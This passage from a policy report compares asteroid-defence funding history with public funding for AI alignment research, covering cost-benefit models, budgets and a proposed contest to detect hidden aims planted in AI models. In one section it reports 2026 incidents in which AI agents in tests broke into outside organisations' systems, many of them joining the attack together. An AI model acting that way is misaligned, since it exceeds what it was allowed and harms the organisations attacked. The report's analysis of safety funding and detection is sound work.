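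Other replies are that AI would continue to advance without alignment research, and that a method that makes systems more useful may still remove more risk than it adds. Governments could also favour work with less commercial value, such as testing for hidden goals. But commercial value makes research easier to fund, just as astronauts' need for destinations once helped the asteroid search, so the projects that are easiest to fund may also speed up AI the most.

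### How much Jones would spend

Jones asks how much of its income a country should give up to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. People in his model lose some enjoyment now when they spend on safety, but they are more likely to live to enjoy the future. Spending is at the right level when another dollar on safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar on everything else. This happens when

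s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here, s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones first tries cautious values for the other two factors, a risk of 1 percent and an η of 0.01. Multiplying all three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so a country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP to reduce the risk.

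His full model gives much larger amounts. In the main case, half of the 1 percent risk is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. The danger comes after ten years, and the calculation excludes future generations.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
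| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent.

Jones also gives an approximate test for when a country should spend nothing:

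ξ × T × W < 1

ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of avoiding that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and the country should spend nothing.

A small risk can still justify spending if reducing it is cheap enough. The danger from 1-kilometre asteroids was far below 0.1 percent a decade, but a few million dollars a year for a survey removed most of it. This made the survey worth about 50 times its cost, even counting only the benefits to Americans. Nobody knows whether alignment research can reduce risk nearly as cheaply. The results of Jones's model depend heavily on how much it assumes spending reduces the risk, and he chose values for this without data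 on what past alignment spending had achieved.

Gilson reports that one percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is about 1,000 times what NASA spent on planetary defense in FY2024 and 12 times the agency's whole budget. The asteroid record gives little reason to expect governments to spend what Jones calculates they should, since NASA spent very little on the 140-metre search in the years when its benefits to Americans alone exceeded its cost. This does not show that Jones's figure is wrong, because he does not predict what governments will spend.

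### Chevalier's test on asteroids

Chevalier compares Jones's values with what the United States has paid for protection from asteroids. She puts the chance that an asteroid devastates the country at 2.4 in a million a year. This is the sum of a 1 in 700,000 chance of an impact that could end civilisation and 2 percent of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a regional one. She uses 2 percent because the United States covers about that share of Earth's surface.

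She guesses that planetary defense has halved this risk, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million people, that comes to about 4,100 lives saved. By spending $3 billion, the country has in effect valued each life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. She concludes that the country spends far too little by that standard.

Her estimate of the lives saved is almost certainly too high, because she treats a regional impact anywhere in the United States as if it would kill every American. Her figures imply about 800 American deaths a year without planetary defense, whereas the National Research Council's estimate of 91 deaths a year worldwide implies about four. Preventing half of those four would save about 19 Americans over ten years, at nearly $160 million each. Even if the work protected people for a century, it would cost about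 $16 million per life saved, twice her benchmark. Her claim of underspending fits the 2000s much better than the decade she examined.

Chevalier also objects, independently of this calculation, to Jones's use of American spending during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. People who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, so it captures only part of the benefit. The amount Americans spend to protect themselves may therefore be a poor guide to how much they would spend to protect the world.

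This explains why governments might spend too little, but the spending is still worthwhile if the benefit to Americans alone exceeds the cost.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley make that argument with methods US agencies already use. They consider spending less than $400 billion over ten years on a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

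If such a catastrophe killed five ninths of the world's people, and Americans died at the same rate, the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, because governments value future benefits less than present ones. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

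These values are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, and less cautious values for a life and for future benefits, the package is worth more than 20 times its cost. They add that a measure too expensive for one country could be worthwhile for several that shared the cost.

The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1 points, which is a judgement and covers the whole package. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of that package. On the same cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10 percent per century is roughly 1 percent per decade, so the money would need to remove only about one part in 700 of the AI risk. If the true risk were 100 times smaller, it would need to remove about one part in 7. The case for some spending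 therefore allows for considerable, though not unlimited, doubt about the risk.

Jones's one percent of GDP is about 300 times the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI. The difference comes more from the question each asks than from how dangerous they think AI is. Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a list of measures and check that the benefits justify it, while Jones keeps adding money until another dollar would no longer be worthwhile. He does not model whether there are enough trained researchers to use hundreds of billions of dollars.

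The asteroid search had already tested Shulman and Thornley's approach in politics. NASA's 2003 cost-benefit study influenced the target that Congress set, but it did not secure the funding.

### Whether asteroids are the easy case

Governments were slow to fund asteroid defense even though scientists agreed on the nature of the hazard, the early searches were cheap, the public approved and no industry opposed the work. They may be slower still to fund protection against AI, where experts dispute the risk and one country cannot provide all the protection. Chevalier suggests that voters may be poor at judging small probabilities, and that this is a greater obstacle with AI because nobody can tell them what the probability is.

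A more hopeful reading is that alignment research could attract money through its side benefits. Asteroid funding rose when the search could help astronauts and when a laboratory needed a new mission, so these side benefits may have mattered more than the strength of the scientific case. Alignment research has larger ones, because companies, hospitals and armed forces all want AI systems they can rely on, while hardly anyone has a use for an asteroid catalogue apart from science and protection.

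AI failures are also more visible. No asteroid of 140 metres or larger has struck in recorded history, so voters have never seen the kind of disaster the search is meant to prevent. AI systems already fail often, and some have broken into real organisations' computers during badly configured tests, as Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Visible failures may not lead to more spending, since Chelyabinsk produced no visible jump in the budget. But Chelyabinsk was a single event, and repeated AI failures might sustain public pressure for longer.

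The evidence better supports the hopeful reading about when money might arrive, because asteroid funding followed side benefits more closely than it followed the danger. There is less support for it about what the money would buy, since Congress increased DART's budget while the search for asteroids lost funding. Public money for AI safety could similarly go to making today's products reliable, with much less for the harder problem of controlling systems more capable than their developers.

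## Which parts of the asteroid funding path could serve alignment research

Governments have begun to fund alignment research, but the amounts are small compared with NASA's asteroid budget. Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope alone $300 million for FY2026. In the same fiscal year, Britain's AI Security Institute announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, an international fund it leads. The grants totaled just over £27 million (about $36 million) for some 60 projects, and companies and charities supplied part of the money.

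### What governments spend now

Official figures for AI safety funding usually mix alignment research with testing. Testers measure what an AI system can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, while alignment researchers try to change how the system behaves. The Alignment Project funds only alignment research. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires applicants to work either on stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or on designing systems that do not attempt them.

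The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress allotted it $10 million for FY2026, part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *NIST Budget Update* (2026), NIST officials Gates and Szakal put CAISI's budget at $11 million. CAISI mostly tests AI systems, so probably little of this money goes to alignment research.

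| Funding | Amount | Main purpose | Share of NEO Surveyor's FY2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, FY2026 | $10 million to $11 million | Testing and standards | 3% to 4% |
| Other AI work at NIST, FY2026 | About $45 million | Research and measurement | 15% |
| UK AI Security Institute, one year | About $80 million | Testing and research | 27% |
| Alignment Project, first round in total | About $36 million | Alignment research | 12% |

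The figure for the AI Security Institute is an estimate based on the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), which put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. The last two rows may overlap, because the institute runs the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That leaves about £21 million from everyone else, including Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes as backers, but their shares are not public.

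Spending elsewhere is harder to compare. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI in 2023, partly with charitable money. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute. The European Union does not appear to publish a separate figure for alignment research.

Other spending can easily be mistaken for alignment research. Britain has awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and public systems from AI risks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. That work could limit the harm from a badly behaved AI system without making the system behave better. The largest sums are for using AI. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is nearly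 140 times the first round of the Alignment Project.

Charities have long paid for some work on remote dangers, partly because many donors expect governments to neglect it. Stanford professor Rob Reich argued in 2013 that elected officials need quick results to win re-election, which leaves long-term experiments to foundations. In 2022 Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* used planetary defense as a counterexample. NASA's programme was due to receive $142.7 million a year, $55 million more than the agency had requested, and Axios thought private donors would never have paid for DART.

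The example shows that politicians will sometimes pay for protection they may not live to see used. But Axios was writing in a year when funding was good, long after the small budgets of the 2000s, and it offered no evidence that donors would have refused to fund DART. The history fits a more modest claim, that governments can eventually provide large sums but may take decades to start.

### A plan with prices

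In 2003 NASA's experts gave Congress several designs for an asteroid search, with a cost and an expected result for each. No government appears to have published anything similar for alignment research. President Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, according to the Associated Press. Even with a good report on the danger, a budget official would not know what another $100 million could buy.

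The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at that average would have cost about £18 million ($25 million), a twelfth of what NEO Surveyor received in FY2026.

That is probably more than the shortlist could have used well, since reviewers may have rejected some of the 41 for good reasons. But it is weak evidence of how much the whole field could use. Funding all 800 applications would have cost about £360 million, most of it for projects that failed the first stage. An official study could narrow this range by asking reviewers how many more projects they would have supported with twice or ten times the money. It could also ask whether the field was short of good ideas, trained researchers or computing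 power, because each shortage would need a different kind of spending.

Such a study might still bring in no money, as happened after 2003. A study of alignment research would be more useful if it came out while officials were preparing a budget and included an option small enough to adopt at once. Shoemaker's group offered a cheaper option of that kind in 1995, though NASA took three years to adopt the goal.

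### A goal that auditors could check

The 90 percent target gave auditors a reason to press NASA. Alignment as a whole has no comparable measure, but Congress could set a target for a narrower research problem where the testers already know the answers.

A government laboratory could take 400 copies of existing AI systems and train 200 of them to have a hidden aim, such as favouring one supplier in every purchasing report. Outside teams would then try to work out which systems had a hidden aim and what it was. The goal might be to find 90 percent of the hidden aims by a fixed date while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of the other systems.

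Testing more systems gives a more precise estimate of a team's success rate. If a team found 18 of 20 hidden aims, its true success rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent. If it found 180 of 200, the range would narrow to between 85 and 94 percent. The test also needs the limit on false alarms, because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by reporting a hidden aim in every system.

This would be a better measure than survey completeness in one respect, because the laboratory would know exactly how many aims it had planted, while astronomers have to estimate how many asteroids they have missed. But an aim that arises by accident during training may be harder to find than one that engineers planted deliberately. Teams might also learn to recognise the laboratory's methods instead of hidden aims in general, so the laboratory would have to keep changing its methods. Even then, a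 good score would not prove that a commercial system was safe.

A more basic goal, a standard safety test for AI agents, may have to come first. These agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that nobody has a standard way to test how safely they behave in the real world. Earlier methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Congress could ask NIST for a standard test that examines every step an agent takes. This would be testing rather than alignment research, but researchers need some such measure to know whether an alignment method works.

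Any goal of this kind could become another unfunded mandate. A House bill would provide $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Its Republican supporters hope to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The annual sum is about ten times CAISI's current budget. However, a bill like this normally only authorizes spending, and appropriators could later provide much less.

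Congress could count the deadline from the first year it provides an agreed minimum of funding. Legislators then couldn't set a date, withhold the money and blame the agency for missing it. But a hostile Congress could cancel the goal by never providing the minimum.

### Yearly reports and an office to write them

The 2022 law requires NASA to report yearly on the asteroid search, but the effect of these reports is hard to separate from that of DART's success and NEO Surveyor's progress. Outside audits have a clearer record, since NASA created its planetary defense office after one and committed money to NEO Surveyor after another.

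CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why, according to the Associated Press. A useful yearly report on alignment research would compare the money needed with the money received, and list missed goals and abandoned projects. Outside auditors should be able to check it.

The White House has also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the President could give CAISI more influence and money, and their argument has some support because planetary defense suffered from low standing inside NASA. But astronomers everywhere could always check NASA's progress by using the asteroid catalogue. CAISI would need to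 publish its results to have the same protection.

A named office also needs enough staff. NASA's planetary defense office has averaged about 4.5 full-time posts since 2016, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, and it struggled to plan or argue for its programme. CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent head. One director lasted days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and already runs a grant programme. An American office could copy this by hiring people to choose and supervise research grants, separately from those who test new AI systems, so that urgent tests don't pull staff away from the grants.

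OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Industry support could help an office survive budget disputes, as the laboratory that built DART helped planetary defense. But an AI developer might want lenient treatment from the office that tests its products, whereas that laboratory had no reason to want NASA to overlook dangerous asteroids.

### A budget line that lasts

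Alignment projects that compete for general AI research money could lose out, just as NEO Surveyor's forerunner lost to missions with more scientific promise. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies AI research at the NSF and NIST as a way to make the United States more competitive. A project that makes AI faster or cheaper fits that purpose more obviously than one that finds faults in it. Academic reviewers also tend to favour new ideas, whereas protective work often means repeating a test or showing that a promising method fails.

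A separate budget line for alignment research would let reviewers judge projects by how much they might reduce the danger. Its funding would need to be separate from funding for testing, or testing could crowd out research, as DART once crowded out the asteroid search.

Britain's experience shows that even a dedicated fund can lapse. The Alignment Project began with £15 million in 2025, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported, and grew to £27 million as more backers joined. In February 2026 the government promised to open a second round that summer. By mid-August the AI Security Institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

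A one-year funding gap can be expensive, as it was for NEO Surveyor. An alignment research group has fewer contracts to renegotiate than a spacecraft mission, but its students and engineers may take other jobs, and their replacements need time to learn the work. Multi-year grants would reduce this risk if the government set aside the full amount at the start. A separate budget line would still have to keep its funding after its most popular project ended, which planetary defense has yet to do.

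### A public demonstration

DART gave the public a simple result on a known date. AI failures have already shown the public what can go wrong, but a demonstration like DART would have to show that a remedy works. A test of whether teams can find hidden aims in AI systems could do this. After the teams had searched, the laboratory would reveal on a fixed day which systems had hidden aims, and anyone could see how many the teams had found.

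It should also be fairly cheap, since the teams would work on existing AI systems. The Alignment Project's largest grants are £1 million. Giving twenty teams that amount each would cost £20 million, or about $27 million, a twelfth of DART's cost. The laboratory's own work would cost extra.

A successful contest could do harm if legislators concluded that the problem was solved. A contest with planted aims would leave as much uncertainty about other AI systems as DART did about other asteroids, and that uncertainty might grow as AI systems became more capable. The contest could also draw money away from slower research. Congress could prevent that by increasing the research budget to cover the contest.

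### Attaching research to what agencies already want

Linking the work to an existing mission, such as the plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, has the best record of raising money of any part of the asteroid path. CAISI's budget request follows a similar pattern. For FY2027 the administration proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratories as a whole by 14 percent. Gates and Szakal explain that the extra money would help American AI dominate world markets and pay for studying Chinese models and testing for cyber and biological threats, but they do not mention alignment research.

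The UK government also linked alignment to commercial goals, arguing at the fund's launch that people would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it. That argument helps win support, but it favours research that makes today's products more reliable.

A better link might be to agencies that plan to rely on AI agents themselves. Britain intends to spend £60 million on a National Cyber Shield that will use them to defend computer networks, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. An agent with access to sensitive networks could do serious damage if it exceeded its instructions, so the officials in charge have their own reason to want alignment research. Setting aside 5 percent of the project's funding for that research would provide £3 million. The same share of the $5 billion American pledge would be $250 million, almost as much as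 NEO Surveyor received in FY2026.

Relabeling ordinary software testing as alignment research is the obvious way to get around such a rule. To prevent this, officials could apply the Alignment Project's two questions to every grant. The research might also stop when the larger project ended, unless the law set a separate goal for it, as it did for the asteroid search.

### The incidents of 2026 as a test

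Dreier's history of planetary defense suggests that frightening events lead to new policy but not to much money. AI incidents between July and September 2026 offer a new test of that pattern. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. News emerged in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

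| Date in 2026 | Government response | New money for alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | White House accord with six technology companies | None announced |
| October | A "Super Intelligence Force" led by the US intelligence chief | None announced |
| 24 October | UK package of about £600 million | Possible, but no separate amount |
| 10 November | US bill requiring government reviews of powerful AI models | None reported |
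| 12 November | Senate committee's spending proposal for FY2027 | No separate amount in the committee's summary |
| November | New AI safety caucus in the House | None announced |

The White House accord covers companies' internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to an earlier Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. The November bill would go further by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, usually for 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House caucus plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress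 after incidents.

Through November, no known American response to the incidents included new money for alignment research. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion for the NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST, and mentions AI only as one of several fields where the country should stay ahead.

Two American proposals began before the incidents, so they are not exceptions. Gates and Szakal presented the proposed increase for CAISI on 16 June. Later that month the House science committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The incidents may still help either proposal pass.

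The American record so far supports Dreier, but it is too early to judge fairly. Congress had passed no regular FY2027 appropriations by 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and the government was still running on a stopgap law in late November. The FY2028 request, normally due in February 2027, is the first presidential request that could fully reflect the incidents.

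Britain acted faster, and its October package included an extra £120 million for testing and research at the AI Security Institute. AFP linked the package to concern about the incidents, although the government announced it four days before an annual budget update and may have already planned some of it. It is unclear how many years the £120 million covers. The money would raise the institute's estimated annual budget by about two thirds if spread over three years, or triple it if spent in one.

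This is evidence against a strict version of Dreier's rule. Events may bring in money more easily when, as in Britain, a large institute already exists that can use it and governments can usually get their budgets through Parliament. But much of the package went to established concerns, including £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence, according to Eastern Eye. Alignment research may get some or none of the institute's share.

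Voter pressure could also make AI different from asteroids. In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The asteroid search never had that kind of pressure. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so many respondents may have been thinking of electricity bills or land use. Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to concentrate on rules and oversight. Such rules could increase private spending on alignment research if they required developers to show that they could control a system before releasing it.

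### Shortening a 32-year path

Congress asked for the first asteroid studies in September 1990. DART hit its target 32 years later, and NASA has committed to launching NEO Surveyor by June 2028, almost 38 years after the request. Building spacecraft accounts for only part of that time.

| Step | Dates | Years | How alignment research could move faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 1990–1992 | 2 | Award grants while the study is under way |
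| Adoption of the first goal | 1992–1998 | 6 | Fund a small programme before settling on a goal |
| Second goal, from study to law | 1998–2005 | 7 | Compare several goals in the first study |
| First large budget request | 2005–2010 | 5 | Request money in the same year as the law |
| Creation of an office | 2010–2016 | 6 | Expand an existing office |
| DART, from first funding to impact | 2016–2022 | 6 | Use existing AI systems for the demonstration |

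More than half of the 32 years were spent turning a study into a goal, a law into a budget request, and a growing budget into an office. None of these steps depended on new technology. NEO Surveyor lost more than four years to similar causes, first after its forerunner was not selected and then after the FY2023 budget cut.

Alignment research can start much sooner than a space mission because it needs no launch. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its announcement in summer 2025 to its first grants. A government could fund a similar round of grants while experts prepared a study with cost estimates and NIST developed a standard test. Researchers would then learn which measures work before Congress wrote one into law.

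The American budget cycle is harder to shorten. If the FY2028 request included a budget line for alignment research and Congress agreed, the money would become available in October 2027 at the earliest. If choosing projects then took seven months and the work took 18, the first public contest to find hidden aims could take place in late 2029, a little over three years after the incidents. Each year without a regular appropriation could delay it by another year. CAISI or the NSF could give small grants from existing budgets before then, but they would have to take the money from other work.

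A measure of alignment should be tested before Congress sets a deadline for meeting it. Congress set the 2005 Act's deadline before NASA had a plan. If it set one for a poor measure of alignment, researchers might spend years improving a score that had little to do with safety. A trial of the hidden-aim contest with perhaps 20 systems would be too imprecise to judge success against a 90 percent goal, but it could show within a year whether teams were finding the aims or only recognising how the laboratory had planted them.
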